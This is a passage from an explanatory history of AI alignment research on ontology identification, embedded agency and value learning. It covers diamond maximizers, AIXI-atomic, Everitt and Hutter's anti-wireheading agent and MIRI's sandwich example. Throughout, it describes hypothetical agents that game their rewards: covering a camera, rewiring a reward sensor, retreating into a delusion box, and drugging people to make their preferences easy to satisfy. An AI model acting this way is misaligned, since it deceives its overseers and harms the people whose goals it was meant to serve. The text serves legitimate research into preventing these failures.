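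$$\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\,S_q(A),$$

which favours short programs as before. The weighting has to cover many environments, because if only one counted, the best "learner" would be a program with that environment written into it. Solomonoff induction is the idealized solution to the problem that these choices define.

Soares finds that all three choices break down when the learner is part of the environment.

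Hardly any of the programs that print bits contain the learner, so it would be strange to use all of them as test environments. A natural fix is to keep only those that embed the learner's algorithm, but Soares reports that intuitions about embedding have been hard to formalize. A laptop can clearly run a spreadsheet, but with a contrived enough codebook, someone could also interpret the motion of molecules in a rock as the same calculation. A definition has to exclude the rock without excluding unfamiliar kinds of computer. The set of environments must also include the real world, whatever its physics turns out to be.

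Unlike Solomonoff's learner, which can only observe, an embedded learner can build new sensors or change its surroundings to make them easier to predict. A robot that taped over its camera would predict a series of black images with almost no loss, so Solomonoff's scoring rule, applied unchanged, would reward it for covering the camera. The environment can also alter the learner's internal workings, and the boundary between learner and environment can move.

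A distribution over programs can favor simpler ones by favoring shorter ones, since a program's length can be measured in bits. It is less clear what "simpler" should mean for a distribution over possible realities, because nobody has yet defined the set of those realities.

Soares thought any answers would almost certainly be uncomputable, like Solomonoff's method, but wanted them for the concepts they would provide. He found Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's 2012 definition of a "space-time embedded" agent of little help here, because it requires somebody to supply a distribution that already describes our beliefs about the environment.

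### An inductor that rules itself out

Solomonoff's predictor can handle every computable environment because it is larger than all of them. Soares shows that it does not work to shrink the predictor by applying the limits of Hutter's bounded AIXI, which restrict programs to $l$ bits and $t$ steps per observation.

If $l = 20$ and $t = 1{,}000$, the inductor's running time, on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$, is about a billion steps per observation, while every world it considers takes at most a thousand. Any world that contains the inductor, including the real one, has to carry out all of the inductor's steps, so it needs far more than a thousand and the inductor gives it zero probability. Raising $t$ doesn't help, because the inductor's own running time rises with it.

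For prediction alone, this may do less harm than it seems. A short, fast program might forecast the camera images well enough without containing the inductor, just as a weather forecaster can ignore the heat from her own computer. The missing worlds matter when what happens next depends on the agent's own hardware.

Soares concludes that an embedded agent has to reason about environments it cannot compute. Naturalized induction therefore depends on logical uncertainty, which Soares and Fallenstein illustrate with a Rube Goldberg machine inside a box that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory can describe uncertainty about which machine is in the box, but not the uncertainty of someone who has the complete blueprint and still can't work out where the ball will land. An agent inside a large world is nearly always in the latter position.

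### The Heating Up game

Soares uses a small game to show what Hutter's framework for acting agents leaves out. An agent faces a box containing ten prizes. Action $P$ takes one prize. Action $X$ opens the box and takes all ten, but to perform it the agent has to reverse a hash, a mathematical scrambling function that takes a lot of computation to undo. Computation produces heat, and if the box's thermometer shows that the agent is too hot, the box destroys itself and the prizes. An agent that stays cool gets a reward of 1 for $P$ or 10 for $X$, and one that overheats gets 0 whichever action it takes.

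No environment in Hutter's framework can represent this game, because an environment there is a program that receives only the agent's actions. Suppose two agents both output $X$, one after a long, hot calculation and the other by a lucky guess. The first should score 0 and the second 10, but the environment program receives the same symbol from both, so it has to treat them alike. A designer could add the agent's temperature to the list of outputs, but heat is only one way hardware affects its surroundings, and the designer would have to think of all the others.

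The game also raises the problem of counterfactuals. Suppose a deterministic agent thinks briefly and takes one prize. To judge that choice, an evaluator must know what the agent would have received for $X$. If she imagines the same cool agent somehow producing $X$, the answer is 10 and the agent chose badly. If she imagines that it first calculated $X$, it may have overheated, in which case the answer is 0 and the agent chose well. Soares says that the answer depends on the environment and the agent's hardware, and that a theory would first have to locate the agent in its environment and then identify the actions it could have taken.

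In this game, it is clear what counts as a prize. The difficulty comes entirely from the agent being part of the world, and it would remain even if every goal could be translated perfectly into every model.

### Reading a goal in an environment's history

Ontology identification is hard for a separate reason, which Soares isolates by assuming a clean boundary between agent and environment. Hutter's framework then works as intended, but it scores agents by the reward they receive. That score measures success at a real task only if doing the task is always the easiest way to get the reward, which Soares considers nearly impossible to guarantee. He cites an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in which an evolutionary search program was meant to design an oscillating circuit. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

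The evaluator therefore has to look at what happened in the environment as well as at what the agent observed. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives an agent the score

$$\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\,R_q(A),$$

where $R_q(A)$ is the total reward that agent $A$ receives in environment $q$. Calculating $R_q(A)$ is easy in principle, because the reward is a labelled part of every input. For a goal about the world, the evaluator has to replace it with some function $V(q,h)$, which takes the environment program and the history $h$ of actions and observations and returns how far the agent achieved the goal.

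Soares uses the example of making diamond, defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, because it avoids philosophical disputes about what is valuable. Even so, nobody knows how to write $V$ for this goal. An environment program is a set of rules for manipulating symbols, and none of the symbols is labeled "carbon". One program might simulate a stone atom by atom, while another might store a huge table of the images a camera would record in every situation. The two could send the agent exactly the same inputs, although only the first contains anything like a diamond. So $V$ cannot depend on the inputs and outputs alone, and writing it requires a way to find atoms in the workings of an arbitrary program.

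Soares describes ontology identification as the last step in specifying the problem that a real agent faces. Without $V$, a researcher cannot say what it would mean for one design to be better than another, let alone prove that a particular design is good. This changes de Blanc's problem. The researcher evaluating the agent is now the first to need an answer, and she needs it even if the agent never changes its model. A change of model adds to the difficulty because she or the agent must then find the goal's terms again.

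In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein also asked which types of world-model are amenable to ontology identification. This left open the possibility of building agents that use only those types, which de Blanc's method did not allow. A table of camera images would be a poor candidate, even if its predictions were accurate.

Soares thought it plausible that any detailed model of a world with diamonds in it would contain something roughly corresponding to atoms. He compared this to the way an atomic model contains systems that correspond to water, although water is not one of its basic entities. He gave no argument for this intuition and warned that the correspondence might be convoluted and full of edge cases. Wentworth later expressed a similar hope about trees and windows.

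### Learning a goal from labelled examples

A programmer who cannot write down a goal might still be able to teach it. People find it very hard to write a rule that recognizes cats in pictures, but they can train a program on pictures labelled "cat" and "not cat". In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) considers using labelled examples in the same way to teach an agent which outcomes are good.

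In his example, programmers with an atomic model of physics train a system to produce diamond. They label each training outcome with its number of suitably bonded carbon atoms. They also inspect the system's initial world-model and hard-code a tool that finds the atoms in it. The system later develops a nuclear model, whose basic entities are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool looks for carbon atoms among the basic entities, finds none, and reports that no outcome contains diamond.

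The thermostat agent's utility function returned no number for a quantum state. This system gets a number, zero, for every outcome under its best theory, and so it can go on acting. Suppose that it gives the nuclear model a probability of 0.999999 and the old atomic model the rest. The expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$0.999999\times 0+0.000001\times U_{\text{atomic}}(a),$$

where $U_{\text{atomic}}(a)$ is the amount of diamond that $a$ would produce if the atomic model were true. Only the second term varies between actions, so the system chooses as if it were certain of a theory that it considers almost certainly false. It would put all its effort into plans that pay off only if basic carbon atoms are hiding somewhere. To a programmer watching from outside, it might look busy and purposeful.

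The system should work out that nuclei with six protons are the carbon atoms its programmers meant. Soares suggests one possible method, which he calls re-binding the value labels. A system that builds a model from sense data already has methods for inferring what caused an observation. It could use the same methods to infer what the programmers had labelled, and repeat the inference from the training data whenever it adopted a better model.

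Re-binding labels to a new world-model works only if the labels connect to observations. Soares and Fallenstein mention two options in the agenda. If programmers attach the labels directly to states of the world-model, the labels lose their meaning when the model is replaced. If they attach them to observations, such as video of a stone in a laboratory, the system has to learn which things in its model the labels refer to, but it can learn this again when the model changes. De Blanc's method compared the structure of two models and used no examples. Re-binding uses the evidence of what the programmers were pointing at, which might include details that their utility function left out, such as a charging socket near a particular square in the corridor.

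The evidence can still fit more than one answer. Soares retells a well-known parable about a program trained to spot tanks hidden in woods. It did well on the original photographs but badly on new ones, because all the pictures with tanks came from a cloudy day and it had learned to recognize dull light. A re-binding system would face a similar ambiguity at every step from the stone to the recording. The label "diamond" could refer to the stone, the light it reflects or the image in the camera, which always occur together in ordinary footage. If the system settled on the image, a photograph would satisfy its goal, as with the agent rewarded for smiling faces.

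As a safeguard, Soares proposes that the system notice what its training data leave open and ask the programmers about it. He admits that this is hard to get right. A system might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about differences in elevation, and the programmers might lose interest before it asked whether happy-looking people need to have brains.

A better-informed system might not need to ask so often, because it could use a model of its operators to infer what they intended. Ontology identification is also a problem here, because the system has to keep track of which part of its model represents the operator as that part changes from a simple reward function into a collection of cells, then atoms, then quantum fields.

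### Multi-level world-models and the case for abstraction

Soares thought that re-binding needed new ideas before anyone could formalize it. He suspected that progress would require a better understanding of algorithms that build multi-level world-models from sense data. Such a model describes the same things at several levels of detail, so it might contain a ring, the diamond in the ring, the carbon atoms and the protons. People rarely think about their surroundings in terms of atoms, and goals usually belong to one of the higher levels. If the system kept its higher levels when it replaced the lowest one, a label attached to "diamond" might survive the discovery of protons. Soares added that the labelled states might not correspond cleanly to any single level, so somebody would still need a reliable way to find the right one.

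MIRI's agenda showed an interest in abstraction as early as 2014. In its original text, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) listed multi-level world-models as a technical problem and asked how to build such models from sense data in a way that makes ontology identification possible. Soares also wrote, in the world-models paper, that researchers must find in a model of reality "the flawed and leaky abstractions with respect to which our goals are defined".

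They are weaker evidence that the agenda called for a theory of abstraction. Soares and Fallenstein put multi-level models under value learning rather than realistic world-models, and gave the problem no supporting paper. MIRI's accompanying annotated bibliography sorts recent research into six topics, none of which is abstraction. Moreover, Soares and Fallenstein asked for algorithms. An engineer could meet that request with a learning method that happened to produce useful levels, without knowing why those levels appeared or whether another learner would arrive at the same ones. A theory of abstraction has to explain which information each level keeps and why.

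The passages show at most that MIRI's researchers had identified a missing part that such a theory might supply, and had said what they wanted it for. Later work on abstraction meets that need to the extent that it helps someone find what a goal refers to. It would not have replaced the agenda's work on decision theory. Even if an agent in the Heating Up game had an excellent multi-level model of the box, the prizes and its own circuits, its designers would still have to define what would have happened if it had chosen $X$.

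## 2015–2016: the diamond maximizer and goals defined on a learned model

Soares used diamond to show how hard it is to score an agent by what happens in its environment. Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the same example into its own research problem in *Ontology identification problem*. The page was online by early 2016 on Arbital, a website he had started for discussing AI safety. The task is to write a program that would turn as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond. The program may need more computing power than any real computer could provide, but it should be clear that it would work.

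Yudkowsky chose the other conditions to remove every difficulty except the goal. The diamond maximizer does not reason about its own design and runs on a processor that the rest of the world cannot interfere with. It meets no agents like itself, so it never plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. Its outputs enter the world from outside, as AIXI's do, so every hypothesis about the environment already specifies what would happen if it output something else. Under these conditions, the textbook rule of maximizing expected utility works without modification, and Yudkowsky lists decision theory among the subjects that the setup avoids.

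A hand-written utility function that counts diamonds can still fail in two ways. Yudkowsky calls one unknown substrate, in which nobody knows what diamond ultimately consists of. A programmer can define carbon by its six protons and protons by their quarks, but quarks may be made of something more basic. The other is unknown representation, in which the programmer knows exactly what diamond is but cannot find it in the agent's model. This can happen without any new physics, since an agent that finds a more efficient way to store its knowledge may move its representation of diamond to a different part of the model. Yudkowsky expected this kind of change to happen much earlier than a discovery about what diamonds are.

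AIXI is an extreme case of unknown representation, since its hypotheses can have any internal format as long as their output matches its webcam data. Yudkowsky imagines a program that predicts this data by simulating a large universe, locating a superintelligent civilization that evolves there, and giving that civilization a motive to guess AIXI's next input. To measure the diamond around AIXI, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilization, and decode its thinking. This would work only if the civilization had a concept of diamond and had already calculated the amount.

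### AIXI-atomic

A designer might respond by allowing only hypotheses she can read. Yudkowsky's AIXI-atomic is a version of AIXI that considers only simulated universes of classical atoms. Each atom is an object with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts objects of type 6 whose lists contain exactly four other objects of type 6. Every universe the agent considers has this format, so the function works on all of them.

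Yudkowsky makes two further concessions. Classical physics gets some familiar facts wrong, such as how much ultraviolet light a hot object gives off, so he lets the simulation rules include ad hoc corrections for everything the programmers have observed. He also puts a single enormously powerful computer in each simulated universe, with a known rule for converting the simulated light that reaches its webcam into data. Because this rule supplies the bridge hypothesis, most of the problem of naturalized induction also disappears.

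AIXI-atomic then works much like AIXI, except that for each possible action it adds up the expected amount of diamond instead of the expected reward. This would be a reasonable design in a universe made of classical atoms.

In our universe, the agent will eventually see the results of quantum experiments. It cannot conclude that atoms have nuclei, because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. But a universe of classical atoms can contain a computer that simulates quantum physics. Suppose describing such a computer and its program takes a billion bits, while explaining each quantum experiment as a coincidence in the atoms' starting positions takes a thousand. After more than a million experiments, the computer is the simpler explanation, so the agent comes to believe that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its webcam.

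On this hypothesis, the diamond in an engagement ring is only a pattern in the giant computer's memory, so the agent gives it no value. The agent cares about diamond in the outer universe that houses the computer and chooses its actions for their effects there. Yudkowsky says it is not obvious what the agent would do.

People who know some physics would consider that outer universe absurdly improbable. AIXI-atomic considers it likely only because its designer excluded everything better. Yudkowsky points out that an agent with more sensible beliefs could behave in exactly the same way. Suppose that a second agent also considers quantum universes, but its utility function finds no basic carbon atoms in them and gives them all the same value $c$. If $D(w,a)$ is the amount of diamond in universe $w$ after action $a$, the second agent maximizes

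$$\sum_{w\ \text{atomic}}P(w)\,D(w,a)\;+\sum_{w\ \text{quantum}}P(w)\,c.$$

The second sum is the same for every action, so only the first affects the agent's choice. AIXI-atomic's score is the first sum multiplied by a constant, so the two agents rank their actions identically. Soares's system, which put all its effort into a theory it gave a one-in-a-million chance of being true, was an agent of the second kind. Letting AIXI-atomic believe in quantum physics would therefore correct its beliefs without changing its actions.

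A programmer today could write the utility function in terms of quantum fields, but Yudkowsky points out that physicists have known about these for less than a century. He says that anyone who relies on having found the final ontology should at least clearly mark this as an assumption.

### Redefining carbon

The common-sense response to learning nuclear physics is to decide that a carbon atom is really an atom whose nucleus has six protons, and to count those. Yudkowsky uses the term "utility rebinding" for the problem of getting an agent to do this, and wrote that nobody had a candidate formula for it. That seems slightly too strong, because De Blanc's map $\phi$ is a candidate, although it works only for small finite models and uses only their structure.

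Nuclear physics also introduces distinctions that the atomic model lacked. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two more neutrons, which make it heavier, and half of any sample decays into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. A utility function written for classical atoms does not specify whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond, and no experiment can settle that question.

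Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning somebody we should care about a great deal. Someone who has met only humans and rocks hardly faces the question. But if she redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, she implicitly decides how much a small frontal cortex or a lack of complex language matters. A rule for rebinding can thus settle moral questions without its designer noticing. Yudkowsky suggests separating out a more formal part of the problem, such as how an agent should redefine carbon if carbon-12 were the only isotope, and how it could recognize edge cases and ask about them.

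Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that if humans in a similar position learn that X consists of Y, they should by default value Y as they valued X. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The rule recommends concluding that their bath water is as warm as ever and that warmth has parts, rather than despairing at living in a universe with no basic heat.

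The rule is a claim about what people ought to value, and consistency alone cannot establish it. Someone who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as someone who came to value the motion of particles. The argument is instead meant to persuade people who are still confused that it would not be sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. Dai had doubted that people ever translate their values into physics, but the rule doesn't conflict with that doubt because it concerns what people should do. Heat is a favourable example, as the page acknowledges, because it is fairly easy to picture how fast-moving particles could melt an ice cube.

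Other cases need more than the default. People who used "warm" for both fires and chilli peppers might change how they feel about one of them after learning how different the two are. Or people might have believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and decided that they valued this fluid. Its closest counterpart in modern physics might be electricity, but it would be better for them to return to their original feelings about warmth and start again. A method that maps an old term to its closest match, as de Blanc's does, would choose electricity. Humans can start again because they still have those feelings, but an artificial agent could do so only if it had kept something more basic than its utility function, such as the labelled observations it originally learned from.

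### One name for several problems

Heat is also an easy case for Pärnpuu, who divided ontology identification into several problems that need different methods. When a model becomes more detailed, a bridge law may connect each old term to a new one, as one does between temperature and the motion of molecules, and finding the law is then enough. Pain is harder because it can correspond to different physical states in a human and a chimpanzee, or in one person at different times, so no simple law covers every case. An agent might still recognize pain from behaviour and injuries, though Pärnpuu warns that behaviour can mislead.

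He considers changes like the one from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's the hardest. Following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, he holds that the two theories' concepts have no logical relation, so an agent would need to understand the theories themselves to carry a goal from one to the other. His example seems easier than he suggests, because Einstein's equations give almost exactly the same results as Newton's at everyday speeds. A goal about the mass of parcels in a warehouse would carry over without much trouble.

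Pärnpuu treats changes of context separately. A program that produces text using only letters may discover punctuation, and it should take this into account because doing so will make its writing more human. An agent that drives people to work to help the economy may learn astronomy and conclude that each trip is worth almost nothing on a cosmic scale, but it should disregard this. He suggests that an agent could simulate both models and keep whichever better achieves the original goal, but this works only if the measure of success still applies after the change. The astronomy example is also incomplete, because dividing every utility by the same huge number doesn't change the agent's preferences.

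Pärnpuu concedes that most real cases mix several of these problems, but his distinctions are still useful for judging the diamond example. Apart from the isotopes, carbon atoms have a straightforward bridge law, so a method that rebinds "carbon" correctly might still fail on "pain".

### Finding diamond in a learned model

Nobody can read the hypotheses that AIXI considers, and AIXI-atomic's hypotheses are readable but too few, so Arbital proposes looking for something in between, which it calls a transparent prior. The agent would consider only hypotheses written in a language that a utility function can interpret, but the language would be rich enough to explain any computable data. Yudkowsky's example, which he calls unrealistic, is a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects, repeated at each time step. A utility function can at least refer to the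 cause of a picture in such a model, whereas an arbitrary program need not have a part that corresponds to any cause.

The best network might only simulate some other, unreadable program. A designer cannot prevent this by making the language richer, because any language that can express every computation can also express an interpreter for other languages. The direct description has to be shorter, so that the prior favors it. Simulating a program written in another language adds only the fixed length of the interpreter, so the prior will favor the simulation if describing the world directly in the transparent language adds more length than that. AIXI-atomic's giant computer was an indirect description of this kind.

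Yudkowsky hoped that in a rich enough language, with objects, causes and categories of similar things, the simplest good model of our world would already contain diamond as a natural category. The agent might store it as "Category #803,844", where a program that could read the list of categories could find it. He gave no argument that this would happen. Wentworth's later hope about trees and windows went further in one respect, because he expected many kinds of agents to settle on roughly the same categories without a designer choosing the language for them.

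Even with a readable list of categories, there must be a way to pick out number 803,844. Yudkowsky suggests searching by structure for things made of six each of three kinds of smaller things, with each large thing bonded to four others like itself in a tetrahedral arrangement. The program could repeat the search whenever the model changed. The smaller things are electrons, protons and neutrons, and carbon-14 has eight neutrons, so the search would exclude it even if the designer had not thought about isotopes.

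Alternatively, the agent could identify diamonds as the causes of pictures that people had labelled "diamond". This is close to Soares's re-binding, and the labels would again have to single out the stone. Yudkowsky also describes a stranger difficulty, which he calls Christiano's hack, after Paul Christiano. An advanced AI may know that distant superintelligences could run many simulations of AIs like itself. If it cannot tell whether it is in one, the most probable cause of its data may be whatever those superintelligences chose to put in the simulations.

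Descriptions and labelled pictures may both produce several matches. Yudkowsky thinks the agent should then ask its programmers rather than maximize a weighted mixture of the possibilities. De Blanc's agent used such a mixture when it gave the middle square a utility of 0.496. But an agent that asks its programmers would have to find them in each new model, as Soares's system had to find its operator.

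The last of Yudkowsky's routes is the multi-level map, which Soares also thought was needed. An agent with such a map would think about wings when designing an airplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. Yudkowsky knew of no way to do probability theory with a map like this, even with unlimited computing power, and thought that an account of just two levels would be major progress. He suggested trying half adders, small circuits that add two binary digits. The agent would represent the adder and its logic gates, but fill in the gates only where necessary. It would also have to learn such maps from evidence, not rely on a single map built by hand.

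This route fits awkwardly with the original problem, because Yudkowsky assumed an agent with unlimited computing power. Such an agent can simulate every atom and has no need for a separate concept of wings, so the assumption removes the main reason for an agent to have abstractions.

### Christiano's objection

Christiano objected in the comments on the Arbital page that the difficulty was an artefact of the example. The serious proposals he knew of defined a goal through the agent's perceptions rather than by attaching words by hand to parts of a particular ontology. An agent that has learned from its perceptions what a "programmer" is can relearn this the same way under a new theory of physics. He thought it more likely that the agent's beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust along with its other beliefs and help it choose between theories.

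He argued that diamond is a misleading example because it is so easy to define. It tempts people to specify a model of the world and then point to the diamond in it, an approach that he said everybody agrees would fail for human values. Six months later he still thought the objection serious, and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had reached it independently. When he pressed people at MIRI, they all fell back on a subtler justification that, as far as he knew, nobody had published.

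Much of this is right. Yudkowsky himself presented the problem as one more reason not to write a utility function by hand. He also thought it was one of the problems developers were more likely to avoid in practice, for instance by using an AI whose representation stays fixed or reading through each update to its model.

The best reply is that learning a goal does not remove the need to choose what it refers to. An agent trained on labelled footage like Soares's would still need a rule for preferring a diamond to an image of one, and that rule would have to work on a learned model that nobody wrote. Christiano agreed that there was "some real problem about getting agents to actually care about stuff" in the world, but thought diamond was a strange way to approach it. So he disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about method, and in the 2020s he himself worked on finding human concepts inside a machine's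 model. Whether learning makes ontology identification unnecessary depends on what the actual proposals for learning a goal require of their designers.

### Agents that learn their utility function

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) traces one such proposal, the value-learning agent, to Daniel Dewey's 2011 work. The agent assumes that there is a true utility function over states of the world, but doesn't know what that function is. It treats its observations as evidence about the function and tries to maximize the function.

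Hibbard's agent learns the model and leaves the goal to specifications. It spends an initial period exploring, and then adopts the single program $q$ that best explains its history $h$ of actions and observations. It cannot see the program's internal states, so it averages over the possible sequences $z$ of them:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

If the agent assigns a 70 per cent probability to the dogs in the kitchen being asleep and content (utility 1), and 30 per cent to their having run out of water (utility 0), its utility is 0.7. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard adds that the utility at each step has to depend on the whole history, because the model does. An agent that adopts a better model may therefore revise its opinion of past events. $u_q$ still relies on the designer's specifications to identify dogs in $q$.

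Everitt and Hutter wanted an agent that was as easy to direct as a reward maximizer but had no incentive to tamper with its sensors. In their setup, a judge sees the true state of the world and gives a reward equal to that state's utility. The reward reaches the agent through a sensor that the agent may have altered. The agent uses the reward it receives as evidence about what the judge values.

This is not enough to prevent tampering. Suppose that rewards are 0 or 1, and that the agent thinks the judge is 50 per cent likely to value any given state. An ordinary action then has an expected utility of 0.5. If the agent rewires its sensor to read 1, it will be certain to receive a 1, take this as proof that the judge values worlds with rewired sensors, and assign the outcome a utility of 1. An agent that foresees this will rewire its sensor.

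Everitt and Hutter's solution compares two predictions. $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent will receive reward $r$ in state $s$, and $C(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the true utility of $s$ is $r$. The agent may take an action only if these agree, for every reward, in all the states to which the action might lead. Rewiring fails the test, because it gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1 under $B$ and only 0.5 under $C$. For the actions that pass, they prove that the value of action $a$ reduces to

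$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s),$$

where $C(u)$ is the agent's current probability that $u$ is the true utility function. The received reward has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by faking it.

The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Seeing milk should change a person's estimate of whether there is any inside, but deciding to look should not. Tampering is like deciding to look while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes. Yudkowsky had asked for a proof that an agent would have no incentive to influence what its goal refers to. This result comes close to such a proof for an agent that takes one action and receives one reward.

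It also avoids part of the problem of unknown representation. The designer doesn't have to find the part of the model that records whether the sensor is intact, because the test uses only probabilities that the agent can report. But the candidate utility functions are functions of the model's states, and $C(u)$ has to give the right ones reasonable weight. A designer who cannot read the states has no obvious way to ensure this, and Everitt and Hutter leave it as an open question.

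Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). They argue that Dewey's and Hibbard's frameworks require the designer to supply the form that a state of the world takes, a prior over utility functions, and a model of how utility functions relate to observations. Everitt and Hutter's method helps with the third, but the first two are still missing, and without them no amount of reward can teach the agent a goal about the world. So even proposals that avoid hand-coding the goal leave much of ontology identification unsolved.

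### The sandwich and the delusion box

That paper was MIRI's second research agenda, which deals with systems that resemble those of modern machine learning. Its eight topics do not include decision theory, though Taylor and colleagues say they still consider the earlier agenda valuable. One topic, "generalizable environmental goals", is how to train a system to pursue a goal about its surroundings when the training data consist of sensor readings. In discussing it, they start from a goal and a learned model and ask how to apply the goal to the model, though they never mention ontology identification by name.

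Their example is a system that should put a sandwich in a room. People train it with a camera, a scale and a button that a human presses whenever there is food. An object that weighs as much as a sandwich, and looks like one from where the camera and the human are, would get the same labels as a real sandwich. Better sensors would be harder to fool, but a more capable system could still find a way to fool all of them at once.

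Taylor and colleagues suppose that the system has learned a world-model whose states $S$ are too complicated for anyone to write a utility function on directly. A human puts a real sandwich in the room while the system watches, and the programmers record the state $G$ that the system then believes the world is in. The goal is to reach a state similar to $G$. To define "similar", they use a function $\phi$ that summarizes each state in a short list of numbers (it is unrelated to de Blanc's $\phi$), and set

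$$U(S)=-\|\phi(S)-\phi(G)\|^2.$$

The utility is 0 when the summary of $S$ matches that of $G$ and falls with the square of the distance between them.

They propose choosing $\phi$ so that a simple function of $\phi(S)$ predicts the system's future observations well, for whatever actions it might take. Suppose for illustration that $\phi$ has two numbers. One is the probability that the camera sees something like a sandwich from where it is now, and the other is the probability that it would still see one after moving to the side. The system might bring about any of three states:

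| State | View from the front | View from the side | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a real sandwich | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B: a printed picture in front of the camera and a rock on the scale | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C: a delusion box that simulates a room with a sandwich | 1 | 1 | 0 |

States A and B look the same for now, but moving the camera would reveal the paper. Because $\phi$ has to predict what the system would see after such a move, it distinguishes the two states, and the real sandwich gets the higher utility. The goal no longer depends only on current sensor readings, and specifying it doesn't require a definition of a sandwich.

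A realistic $\phi$ would contain many other numbers. Lighting affects nearly everything a camera sees, so it would probably make up a large part of $\phi$. If switching off the lamp moves $\phi$ by 2 and removing the sandwich moves it by 1, the utilities are −4 and −1, and the system will prefer losing the sandwich to switching off the lamp. A $\phi$ chosen for prediction keeps whatever is useful for predicting, but it doesn't single out the part of the state that the human was trying to demonstrate.

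Taylor and colleagues concentrate on state C, in which the system has unplugged its camera and scale and connected itself to a virtual world that it programmed, like Ring and Orseau's delusion box. Whatever it does from then on, it will see exactly what it would have seen in state A, so a $\phi$ chosen only to predict observations need not distinguish the two states. They expect this failure mainly when the task is very difficult, because a real sandwich is probably easier to make than a virtual world.

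Their suggested repair uses the moment just before the system enters the virtual world, which they call $C_{t-1}$. The system can still back out and see that the table is empty. Since $C_{t-1}$ and A lead to different observations under some actions, $\phi$ should place them far apart. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|\phi(C)-\phi(C_{t-1})\|\;\ge\;\|\phi(C_{t-1})-\phi(A)\|-\|\phi(C)-\phi(A)\|.$$

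If $C_{t-1}$ is at distance 1 from A and C is at distance 0, then $\phi$ must jump by at least 1 when the system enters the box. Taylor and colleagues propose restricting $\phi$ to "slow" features, which cannot make such jumps. With a limit of 0.1 per step, C must stay within 0.1 of $C_{t-1}$ and therefore at least 0.9 from A. If A has the same summary as $G$, the utility of C is then at most −0.81, and the system prefers the real sandwich.

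They present this as an idea that still needs formal work. The repair works only if deceptions are sudden and real achievements are gradual, which leaves at least two difficulties. First, a system could enter the virtual world gradually, for example by replacing a few pixels of the camera's image at a time. Ten steps of 0.1 would take it to A's position without breaking the limit. Second, the limit also applies to honest work. If a waiter puts a sandwich on an empty table in a single time step, $\phi$ can move by only 0.1, although this is the change that the system is supposed to value.

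Before the repair, $\phi$ is an abstraction in the sense later researchers used, because it discards most of the state and keeps what is needed to predict something, in this case the system's own future observations. Later definitions often concern how parts of the world relate to one another. Natural latents, for example, are variables that account for what separate parts have in common. What $\phi$ is chosen to predict matters in state C, where the system is in the delusion box and its future observations don't depend on whether there is a sandwich in the room. A $\phi$ fitted to those observations can drop that fact, but one chosen to predict the afternoon of the person in the room would keep it, because it affects whether she gets lunch. To choose $\phi$ that way, someone would first have to find her in the system's model.

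## 2016–2018: world-models for agents that are part of the world

Yudkowsky set up the diamond problem so that the goal was the only hard part. Other MIRI researchers spent the next two years mostly on the difficulties he had removed. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant regrouped the Agent Foundations agenda into four topics, according to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018). *Embedded Agency*, which he wrote with Abram Demski, presents the four as parts of one problem.

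### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant introduce that problem with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. AIXI is an agent of this kind. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed channels for input and output, she is smaller than her surroundings, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and she consists of the same sort of parts as everything else. These complications inspired the four topics:

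- Decision theory is about how Emmy can pick the best action when her choice is just another fact about the world.
- Embedded world-models are models that fit inside an agent much smaller than the world.
- Robust delegation is about how an agent can trust a more capable successor, or its own future self, with its goals.
- Subsystem alignment is about keeping an agent's parts from working against the agent or each other.

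Their simplest example in decision theory is an agent that must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. Suppose it finds a proof of the sentence "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0." It then takes the five, which makes the sentence true. The first half is true because the agent gets 5, and the second half is true because, in logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. The agent can therefore prove that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, any system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five. A better ontology would not help, because the agent already knows exactly what money is.

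Demski and Garrabrant list seven problems under embedded world-models: realizability, logical uncertainty, high-level models, multi-level models, ontological crises, naturalized induction, and anthropic reasoning (how to reason when several copies of oneself may exist). The 2014 agenda had placed multi-level models under value learning, whereas this list groups them with ontological crises, which such models might help to resolve. Wentworth later used the list to argue for a theory of abstraction.

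Demski and Garrabrant put part of ontology identification under a different heading, robust delegation. There they discuss "stable pointers to value", which are ways for an agent to refer to what people value without gaining a reason to tamper with it. An agent that learns human preferences first has to identify the humans in its world. Even if it succeeds, it might give them a drug that makes them want only more of the drug, because such preferences are easy to satisfy. This arrangement separates the question of how an agent keeps its goal when its model changes from the question of how the goal comes to refer to the right thing, which Soares had treated together.

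### Realizability

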